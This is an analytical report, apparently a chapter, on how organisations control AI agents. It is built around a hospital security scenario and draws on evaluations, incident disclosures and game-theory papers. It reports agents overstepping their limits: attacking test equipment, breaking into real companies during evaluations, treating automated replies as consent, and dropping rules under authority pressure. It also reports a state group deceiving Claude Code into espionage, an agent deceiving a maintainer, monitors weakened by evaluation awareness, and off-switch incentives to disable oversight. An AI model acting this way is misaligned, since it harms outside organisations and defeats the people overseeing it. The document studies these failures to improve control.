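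Another test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in part of the surrounding test equipment, which was easier to break into than the assigned target. Nothing in the task put the equipment off limits. GPT-5.6-Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI designed this test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It says it did not train Astra on similar traps.

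These results rank the two models in the opposite order from AISI's simulation, where Astra did worse. Skill may explain part of the difference, since AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model will fail to complete some. It can't explain all of it, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate. Perhaps training taught Astra to leave test equipment alone without teaching it that strangers' software is also off limits. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't treat a model's good score on one kind of unstated limit as evidence that it will respect another.

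OpenAI also estimated how often Astra would overstep in daily work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6-Sol 73 times. At Astra's rate, a company that gives its agents 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about three serious cases in a five-day week.

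The true difference between the models may be smaller. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. In 9.6% of these tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol. A similar gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness.

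None of these measurements would detect the agent that delayed disconnecting server 12 until two in the morning. An agent that gives up at the first barrier passes the office test, and one that attempts nothing gets a perfect score on ExploitGym's trap. A buyer should therefore ask both how often the agent completed legitimate work and how often it overstepped.

### Asking first

An agent that is unsure of a limit can ask. OpenAI tested this with a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. The company gave agents tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes with and without the policy.

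| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6-Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6-Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed without permission | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

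The policy of asking when in doubt helped GPT-5.6-Sol a great deal, especially with transactions, where it is obvious when to ask. It helped much less with unauthorised disclosure, probably because an agent can disclose data during an otherwise ordinary step without recognising that there is anything to ask about. Astra gained little overall. Its remaining mistakes may mostly be ones it did not anticipate, which the policy can't prevent.

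A request for permission is also useless unless someone answers it. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to ask in 81% of runs and went ahead after receiving only automated messages in 27% of runs. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, yet attacked less often. Operators should therefore count only a real person's consent as approval, and have software enforce this. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Sol still tried to get around a reviewing program's refusal in 5% of runs, though Astra did not.

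Waiting for a person has a cost, which the hospital can compare with the cost of a wrong guess. Let *p* be the chance that the agent has misjudged a limit, *L* the loss if it has, and *d* the expected loss from waiting. If the person who answers will know the right answer, the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *d*.

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that no patients depend on server 12. Cutting off a ward would be 100 times as bad as letting the intruder reach one more machine, and waiting five minutes for an answer gives the intruder a one-in-four chance of reaching one. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, compared with 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for waiting, so the agent should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 99.75% sure.

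The weak point is *p*, the agent's own estimate of its chance of being wrong. An agent that is wrongly certain won't ask. If the hospital makes it ask about nearly everything to compensate, the analyst again gets hundreds of requests in a shift.

Giving clearer orders is easier where it is possible. The hospital can tell the agent that only the machines it lists are in scope, then restrict the agent's credentials and network access to match. AISI is building finer network controls into its practice ranges, on the principle that containment should not depend on a model's choice to stay inside. It is also adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Acceptable means and side effects are much harder to list or to enforce from outside. For example, an agent that can reach only server 12 can still switch it off and destroy the evidence.

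## Aligned control: acting on what the person is taken to want

A hospital can tell its agent what the work is for, even though it can't list every acceptable method and side effect. An agent that knows the analyst wants to find out how an intruder got in has a reason to preserve the evidence on server 12, even if no rule mentions it. Under aligned control, one well-understood purpose can replace many separate limits. But the agent acts on its own understanding of that purpose, which may be wrong and which an attacker may have influenced.

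### Inferring a purpose

The analyst's words are the agent's first evidence of what she wants, but they are rarely enough. "Take server 12 off the network" could be a response to a suspected intrusion or part of routine maintenance. The agent can also consider the context, such as whether she has just been reading security alerts, and what she meant by similar orders before.

Suppose that 10% of the analyst's past disconnection orders followed an intrusion and the rest were for maintenance. She reads the alerts just before 90% of her intrusion orders and 5% of her maintenance orders. Out of 1,000 orders, she would have read the alerts before 90 intrusion orders and 45 maintenance orders. If she has just read the alerts, the chance that she is dealing with an intruder therefore rises from 10% to 67%. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the same evidence affects what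 it does. An attacker using the analyst's stolen account could fake that evidence by opening the alerts first, so that the order looks like an attempt to contain an intruder.

Researchers have turned this kind of inference into training methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's choices and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, under which those choices would be the best available. In an assistance game, the person and the machine share one score, but only the person knows what it rewards, so the machine has to learn this by working with them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, from the same year, as the first scalable approach to such games. AssistanceZero gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. However, someone attacking a hospital has far more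 reason to mislead an assistant than a Minecraft player does.

An agent under implicit control also has to make some inferences to read an order sensibly, but it still carries out the order, so a reviewer can check the log against what the analyst typed. If an agent under aligned control keeps server 12 connected because of the purpose it inferred, the reviewer has to find out what the analyst wanted at the time, and the analyst may never have thought about it.

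### Several meanings of "what the person wants"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an agent could be aligned with. These can lead to six different responses to the analyst's order.

| Target | What the agent acts on | What it might do about server 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Disconnect the server |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by the order | Contain the intruder |
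| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Wait until evening, when she usually takes clinical machines offline |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Contain the intruder but keep the ward's monitoring feed |
| Well-being | What is objectively good for her | Pass the incident to a colleague, because she has worked for fourteen hours |
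| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Put the patients first, whatever suits the analyst |

Aligned control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy define it, starts from the intentions a person expresses. It can easily shift to acting on informed preferences, as it did in the hospital case. The analyst may not have known about the ward, in which case she can't have intended to spare it. The agent kept the feed because she would have wanted that if she had known. Acting on a person's well-being is closer to delegated control.

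Intentions are a better target than literal instructions, but Gabriel points out that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. An agent working at superhuman speed may also face choices about which its operator has formed no intention.

Revealed preferences seem more objective because the agent can observe what people do, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the analyst restarts servers only on Sundays, she may be protecting patients, avoiding complaints, or following her predecessor's habit. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in rare situations such as emergencies. An analyst who has dealt with two intrusions in five years has revealed very little about how she would want the agent to handle a third.

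People may also choose things that harm them, or have preferences about how others should live. Their preferences can adapt to hardship. If the hospital kept refusing the analyst's requests for a second reviewer until she stopped asking, an agent that learns from her behaviour may conclude that she likes working alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, although developers still rely heavily on human preferences.

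Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but someone has to decide what counts as a correction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites methods that try to remove people's cognitive biases from the data before learning what they want. Such methods don't remove malicious aims, because a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt someone. An agent that served only the analyst's well-being might also help her at other people's expense, for instance by deleting the record of her mistaken order before an inquiry could find it.

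Gabriel concludes that agents should follow principles that combine some direction by the person with fixed constraints, and that the hard part is finding a fair way to choose those principles among people who disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of the values, norms and reasons behind them, and as poor targets in themselves. A supplier who promises a hospital that an agent "does what you want" should be able to say which of these meanings applies, and whose wants count when the analyst and the ward disagree.

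### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure what a person wants can propose an action and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to work out when the agent has a reason to do this.

A robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human's off switch, or switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's sole aim is to get the best result for the human.

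If the robot doesn't ask, it can choose whichever of acting and switching off has the higher expected value. That choice is worth max(E[*U*], 0), where *U* is the action's value to the human, E means the expected value, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks a human who judges perfectly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Asking is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than max(E[*U*], 0) and is strictly more whenever *U* could be positive or negative as far as the robot knows. The robot doesn't need an instruction to respect the switch, because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have been a mistake.

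For example, let *U* be +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting alone is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

and asking a perfect judge is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Real judges make mistakes. If the human blocks 20% of good actions and allows half of the bad ones, asking is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × (−20) = 6.2.

She prevents an expected loss of 1 but loses 1.8 by blocking good actions. The robot serves her better by ignoring her, so it no longer has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the child switch it off.

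The result also depends on how uncertain the robot is. If the action is good with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, acting alone is worth only 1, while asking the same fallible human is worth 2.6, and the robot should ask. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

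Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the real value of the action. The second is the loss the robot would expect if her interventions were unrelated to that value. The robot should wait only if Δ is positive.

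An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. It would then be bad at choosing useful actions, especially when it has many options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that in their game the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If it could learn about *U* in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

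### When someone deceives the judge

The original model assumes that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption. This matters in security because an attacker will put the most effort into disguising the most harmful requests.

If the attacker makes every bad action look harmless to the analyst, and she still blocks 20% of the good ones, asking her is now worth 7.2 − 2 = 5.2. If he also makes half of the good actions look dangerous, she blocks all of those and 20% of the rest, and the value of asking her falls to 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. The agent can then learn more from her decisions about what the attacker wants than about what would be good for her. An agent that only calculates expected value would bypass her at this point, and might be right to do so.

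An agent that the attacker has deceived would reason the same way, however. If a planted message convinces it that someone has tricked the analyst, it has a reason to ignore her stop order even though she understands the situation perfectly. The attacker can also remove the agent's doubt about the action. If he persuades it that *U* is positive with probability 0.999, acting alone is worth 9.97 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.99. A few seconds' delay could easily lose more than the 0.02 gained by asking. The off-switch game therefore gives a security team a reason to want uncertain agents, but it doesn't justify letting an agent disable its own off switch.

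Deference can fail even without an attacker or a human error. In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information that the other lacks. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her assistant knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

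| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair do better if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst that old code can do is fail harmlessly. That averages (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Under the best joint policy, the assistant therefore sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person. A security agent and its analyst are often in this position, because the agent knows the network traffic and the analyst knows the hospital.

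Telling the human more helps if she learns everything the agent knows, since the agent can then always defer to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases, giving her only somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes the agent defer less often. The pair's expected result never gets worse, but the human has less control.

Other designs try to keep an agent correctable without relying on its estimate of what the person wants. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) lists several, including indifference, in which the agent's scoring gives it no reason to resist oversight, and ignorance, in which the agent doesn't know that anyone is overseeing it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of separate goals is enough to guarantee correctability in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues'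 game. A proof of this kind holds for agents that maximise the stated goals, and nobody can yet confirm that a trained language model does so.

### A user who lied about the purpose

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

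The group told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also split the work into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and withheld the wider context. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main escalations. It sometimes reported false findings, so the group had to check its results. The length and intensity of the activity eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

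Control largely worked from the group's point of view, since Claude did what they wanted, but it failed from Anthropic's. Claude served a purpose that its users had made up, which is a failure of aligned control. Better inference alone would not have prevented the harm, because an agent that only did what its users wanted would have helped the spies even if it had known who they were. They had to lie because Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but a rule against helping attackers does not work if the system applies it to a false account of what its users are doing.

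A claim to be a professional tester is weak evidence, because honest testers and spies both make it. If 95% of people who ask for such work are honest and everyone claims to be, an agent that hears the claim should still put the chance of dealing with an attacker at 5%. Only evidence that is harder for a spy to produce, such as confirmation from the organisation under test, should change the estimate. Claude also had little chance of seeing the pattern from inside a single task. A monitor that compares activity across sessions and accounts could more easily detect that one "tester" has 30 clients on several continents.

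Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. It believes other leading models would probably behave the same way, but the report includes no test of this. The report also gives no figure for how many similar users Claude turned away, so the case shows that a lie can work but not how often it does.

### Real companies taken for part of an exercise

The users in GTG-1002 misled the model on purpose, whereas the people running the tests misled it by accident in the evaluation incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations while trying to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network.

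The prompt described the models' environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. In a sealed simulation, the missing limit should have been harmless, because the models couldn't have reached anybody. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses with its public products.

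The three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and found a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. Twice it decided that the company must be part of the exercise, and it never stopped on the grounds that the target was real.

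Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. The software stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early on, it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It took the date as proof that somebody had staged the environment, but the date was correct.

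An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine was unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped without being told to. Anthropic says even this model went further than it should have.

The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This is a fair account of how the incidents began, since the people entitled to direct the models had given them false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after working out that its target was a real company. By then its mistake was about what the evaluators wanted, since a model that understood the purpose of the test would have seen that they did not want an outside company's customer data.

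Mythos 5 reasoned about the right question, whether the target was real, but answered it on far too little evidence. If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as solving a practice challenge is good, an agent should proceed only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the target is fake. An unfamiliar date is nowhere near enough evidence for that. The agent could also have stopped and reported its doubt, which would have left the evaluators with just one unfinished run.

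Anthropic suggests that newer models may handle such situations better, since only the newest of the three stopped. It also cautions that these were isolated incidents, with a different scenario for each model. A comparison would have to put all three in the same situation. Accurate information is the more immediate remedy, since Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

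### How good the evidence was by mid-2025

Uuk and colleagues tried to judge from published experiments how likely people are to lose control of such systems, which individual cases don't establish. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They focused mainly on its most severe form, where a system seeks power and resists correction, and reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it.

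Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure (construct validity), covered the whole of that property (content validity), and applied to conditions outside the experiment (external validity). They used the majority rating. Because some studies covered several properties, this produced 25 assessments.

| Property | For | Against | Judgement |
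|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and running copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: keeping to an unintended goal that fitted its training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
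| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The evidence for loss of control has been summarised as "weakly plausible", which describes its quality and direction, not the probability of the risk. The experiments tend to point towards the risk, but they have serious weaknesses. Many put a model in an artificial crisis or gave it a goal that practically invited the behaviour being tested. A model that resists shutdown in such a scenario may be playing the role the prompt suggested.

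No study rated high for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model try to copy itself across the real internet. The only assessment strong enough for a "highly" rating was evidence against the risk, from a study in which models failed tests of situational awareness.

The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception stays weakly plausible, and most of the other properties become speculative. With more generous scoring, agency and strategic deception become highly plausible, and the judgement on situational awareness reverses. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. Even so, the verdict was only "weakly plausible", so the evidence from a broader selection might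 have looked weaker.

The review appeared in 2026, but its search ended in August 2025, and it covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier. It doesn't cover any of the models in Anthropic's July disclosure.

### Whether later incidents change the verdict

Unlike the experiments, the incidents since then involved real organisations and were not staged to provoke the behaviour. They most clearly strengthen the case for agency. In 2025, the evidence for it came from controlled tests, mostly of programming and other technical tasks. GTG-1002 then used a model for most of the work in a campaign against real targets, and Mythos 5 got into the systems of a company that had no part in its test.

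Strategic deception also looks more plausible. Critics of the earlier studies often said that researchers had prompted or strongly guided the model to deceive. In the British AI Security Institute's July test, an agent tried to deceive a real software maintainer without being asked to. The agent was working on a hacking task with the filters switched off, so the test was still far from ordinary use.

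The evidence on situational awareness remains mixed. One model recognised that it had left the exercise and stopped, while another noticed the signs but explained them away. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, so its three incidents add no evidence of autonomous replication or self-preservation.

Incidents are also a poor substitute for experiments in estimating rates. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This ratio doesn't measure how often a model oversteps when it has the chance, because the total includes every run in which internet access was possible. In July, Anthropic was discussing an independent review of the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Until outsiders have done such reviews, much of the evidence comes from the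 companies whose models were involved.

On the evidence so far, "weakly plausible" is too cautious for loss of control in the broad sense that Uuk and colleagues define. Developers failed to predict or steer what their models did to real organisations, and Anthropic did not notice its earliest incidents, from April, until July. These cases give little reason to change that rating for the narrower danger of a system that seeks power and resists correction. The models acted for users who had lied to them or evaluators who had misinformed them, and a hospital's agent could be misled in either way even if it had no aims of its own.

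## Compliant control: holding the system to standing rules

An attacker who lies about the purpose of a task can turn aligned control against the operator. Fewer lies work against a standing rule. If the hospital forbids its agent to disconnect any machine used for patient care without the senior nurse's consent, a false story about why server 12 has to go offline makes no difference, because the rule doesn't depend on the reason. The attacker can still lie about facts the rule does depend on, such as whether server 12 serves any patients.

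"Compliant control", meaning control through standing rules, has no established definition in writing on AI. The closest published idea is policy compliance, which *PROBE* (2026) treats separately from whether an agent completes its task and whether it produces harmful text. It covers which tools an agent may use, what inputs it may give them, which confirmations it must get first, and what it must disclose. For example, a booking agent can book the right flight and write nothing harmful but still break a rule by not asking the customer to confirm.

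An organisation can rely on rules the model was trained to follow, write rules into the instructions for a deployment, or enforce rules through access controls outside the model.

### Rules in training

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Only the developer can change the rules in these documents, and for most hospitals the developer is an outside company. If the model breaks a rule, nothing blocks the action, and the hospital finds out only if somebody notices. The document has to suit every customer, so it can't mention server 12 or say which nurse must consent.

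Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well models follow these documents. They tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a request that applied adversarial pressure, and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o violated the Model Spec's hard constraints in 58 of 160 responses (36%). Claude Haiku violated the hard constraints in Claude's constitution in none of 88 responses, and Claude Sonnet violated them in 3 of 87.

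This comparison favors the Claude models, because every model in the study scored better on the constitution than on the Model Spec. On the Model Spec, the two Claude models violated hard constraints about 19% of the time. The comparison also disadvantages GPT-4o, since the version tested is sixteen months older than that edition of the Model Spec. But GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that edition, still violated 31.7% of the hard constraints on a smaller set of requests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

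The exact rates are uncertain. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models judge a sample of the responses, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5% with one judge and 42.5% with the other. Their method also dropped qualifiers from some rules, which makes violations look more common than they are. The ranking of the models hardly changed between judges, so the results are more useful for choosing a model than for estimating how often it will fail.

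### Rules in written instructions

The hospital can put its own rules in the system prompt and change them within minutes, but so can anyone who gains access to that file. If the model disregards a written rule, again nothing blocks the action. The model may stop following the rule over a long run, or give more weight to text it reads later.

Written instructions can name server 12 and the senior nurse, but they can't enable the agent to check whether a condition is met. A rule requiring the nurse's consent, for example, doesn't help the agent tell whether a message came from her or from someone using her account. Wording can also mislead an agent that is trying to comply. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications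 and switched off security alerts.

A hospital can't just paste the law into the prompt either. Rhodes and Singer had three models judge whether an AI assistant could comply with or break each rule in a single response or action. By majority vote, this was true of 68% of the rules in the developers' documents, but only 25% of those in financial conduct regulations. Most regulations place duties on firms. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, and a model can't follow that as an instruction. Somebody has to translate the hospital's duties into rules for its agent, and may get them wrong.

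### Rules in access controls

Access controls are programs outside the model that enforce rules about which resources the agent may use and what it may do with them. The hospital's administrators and the owners of any outside services the agent uses can change these rules. If the model disregards a rule, its request fails, as it would under an enforced stop order.

Access controls can only permit or block actions, so they can't ensure that an agent warns the ward. They also operate on accounts, machines and data, and can't detect motives.

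*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) sorts recent mechanisms into four families and identifies what each mechanism depends on. The table applies these families to the hospital.

| Family | Use at the hospital | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification and derivation | Turn the nurse's-consent rule into a check that software can run | The check means the same as the rule, and the facts it uses are accurate |
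| Identity and delegation | Give the agent its own account, with limited powers to act for the analyst | The identities are trustworthy, services interpret the limits correctly, and all of them learn when someone withdraws a power |
| Action and resource enforcement | Block a disconnection that lacks consent | Every route to the server passes through the check, and the check knows what each command does |
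| Information-flow control | Keep patient data out of messages to suppliers | Labels record correctly where data came from, and only the right people can allow exceptions |

A rule can get lost between mechanisms that each work properly. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine, and would deliver any message to anyone. They state the condition for avoiding this as

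α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Here P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition requires that the controls let through nothing the policy forbids. They may block some things it permits, though this prevents some useful work. The hospital would violate the condition if it turned its rule about patient care into a credential that simply allows the agent to disconnect servers.

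Software can verify this condition automatically only when a restricted formal language can express both the policy and the effects of every tool, and no unchecked route exists. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among the field's priorities, and permission frameworks third.

### Permitted actions in a forbidden sequence

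Suppose the hospital's agent is allowed to read patient records and email outside suppliers. While investigating the intruder, it opens a patient record on server 12, then sends the server's manufacturer a fault report containing that record. A check that judges each action separately allows both steps. To prevent the disclosure, the check has to record that the agent has read patient data and apply a stricter rule to its next message. Even then, the check can act only on what it observes. If the agent saves its report in a shared folder and another program emails the folder's contents every night, the message may never pass through the check.

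Limits on quantity fail in a similar way. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two purchasing agents, each also allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limit, but the user gets two items. A single agent can also buy twice if its first attempt goes through but times out, and it tries again. One remedy is to require agents to reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it, so that a second agent cannot reserve the same purchase.

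Some rules also require steps in a particular order. *PolicyGuide* (2026) compared an agent with no guard, one with a guard that checks single actions, and one that the proposed system guides through the whole workflow. The table covers telecoms tasks that ended in the correct outcome.

| Arrangement | Compliance of individual steps | Compliance of whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.4% | 35.4% |
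| Guard on single actions | 85.7% | 23.9% |
| Guidance through the workflow | 94.5% | 63.4% |

The guard on single actions did no better on either measure than having no guard. The test was small, with 160 runs for each arrangement, and its designers were testing their own system. But the gap between the two columns is large in every row, so a supplier who quotes only the compliance rate for individual steps tells a hospital little about how often a whole job follows the rules.

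Writing down every forbidden sequence is impractical for open-ended work. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI concluded that it also had to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The question is sensible, but a monitor has to infer a purpose to answer it, and can therefore make the same mistakes as an agent under aligned control.

### When the person who must consent is unreachable

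Suppose the analyst orders the agent to disconnect server 12 while the senior nurse is treating a cardiac arrest and can't answer. If the agent waits, the intruder keeps moving. If it may ignore the rule in an emergency, the rule binds only when the agent sees no emergency, and an attacker can stage one. If the hospital treats five minutes of silence as consent, an attacker who has hijacked the agent can send the request when he knows she is busy.

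The hospital has to settle this before an incident. It can name a deputy. If the nurse and her deputy are each unreachable 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are unreachable at the same time only 1% of the time. But an intruder could cut off both at once by disabling the paging system, so at least one of them should be somewhere staff can reach on foot.

The rule can also allow a smaller step without consent, such as blocking every connection to server 12 except the monitoring feed. The agent under aligned control chose the same step by guesswork, but here the hospital has approved it in advance. Zhou and Zhang use the term "controlled continuation" for mechanisms that let an agent carry on through an alternative or an exception that the policy authorises. Such mechanisms depend on who has the authority to make exceptions. If the analyst can make exceptions from her own account,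 anyone who gets her password may be able to make them too.

Consent can also go out of date. Suppose the nurse agrees to the disconnection at nine o'clock, when the ward is empty. A patient arrives at half past nine, but the disconnection waits in a queue until ten. The record still shows valid consent for an action that now endangers someone. The agent should check again immediately before it acts. A withdrawal of consent, like a stop order, may also come too late.

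### One thousand actions

Even a very reliable agent is likely to break a rule eventually. If each action complies with probability *p*, and the actions are independent, the chance that *n* actions pass without a violation is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For an agent that complies 99.9% of the time,

0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If violations are independent, a system that follows its rules in 99.9% of actions has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a violation. The chance of having no violations falls below 50% after 693 actions. To have a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 without one, the system would need to comply about 99.999% of the time.

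Real violations are probably not independent, since an agent that has misunderstood a rule may break it repeatedly. If violations came in bursts of ten but still averaged one per 1,000 actions, about 90% of runs would be clean and most of the others would contain ten violations.

Adding an outside check can help much more than modestly improving the model. If an agent attempts a violation in one of every 1,000 actions and access controls block 99% of those attempts, only one action in 100,000 breaks a rule. The chance of completing 1,000 actions without a violation then rises from 37% to 99%. This applies only to rules that can be written as access controls.

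### Compliance under pressure

Measured compliance can be far below 99.9% when somebody pushes an agent to break its rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks in simulated workplaces, with a "Compliance Charter" in the system prompt and rules drawn from data protection law, the EU AI Act and security standards. Some requests applied social pressure, such as an urgent deadline or an instruction from someone posing as the chief executive. The study's compliance rate is the average share of applicable rules that the agents followed, weighted by how serious each violation would be.

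| Model | No pressure | Urgency | Authority | Authority and urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.2% | 82.1% | 78.5% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 62.5% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 75.4% | 62.1% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.0% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.3% | 45.8% | 30.1% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 48.9% | 35.6% | 22.4% |

Pressure from authority reduced compliance more than any other single kind of pressure, by an average of 49 percentage points. This is a failure of compliant control, because a standing rule is supposed to apply to people of every rank. The models seem to have treated the charter as a default that a senior person could waive. GPT-5 still completed 98.2% of its tasks under combined pressure, so a company that tracked only finished work would not have noticed the problem.

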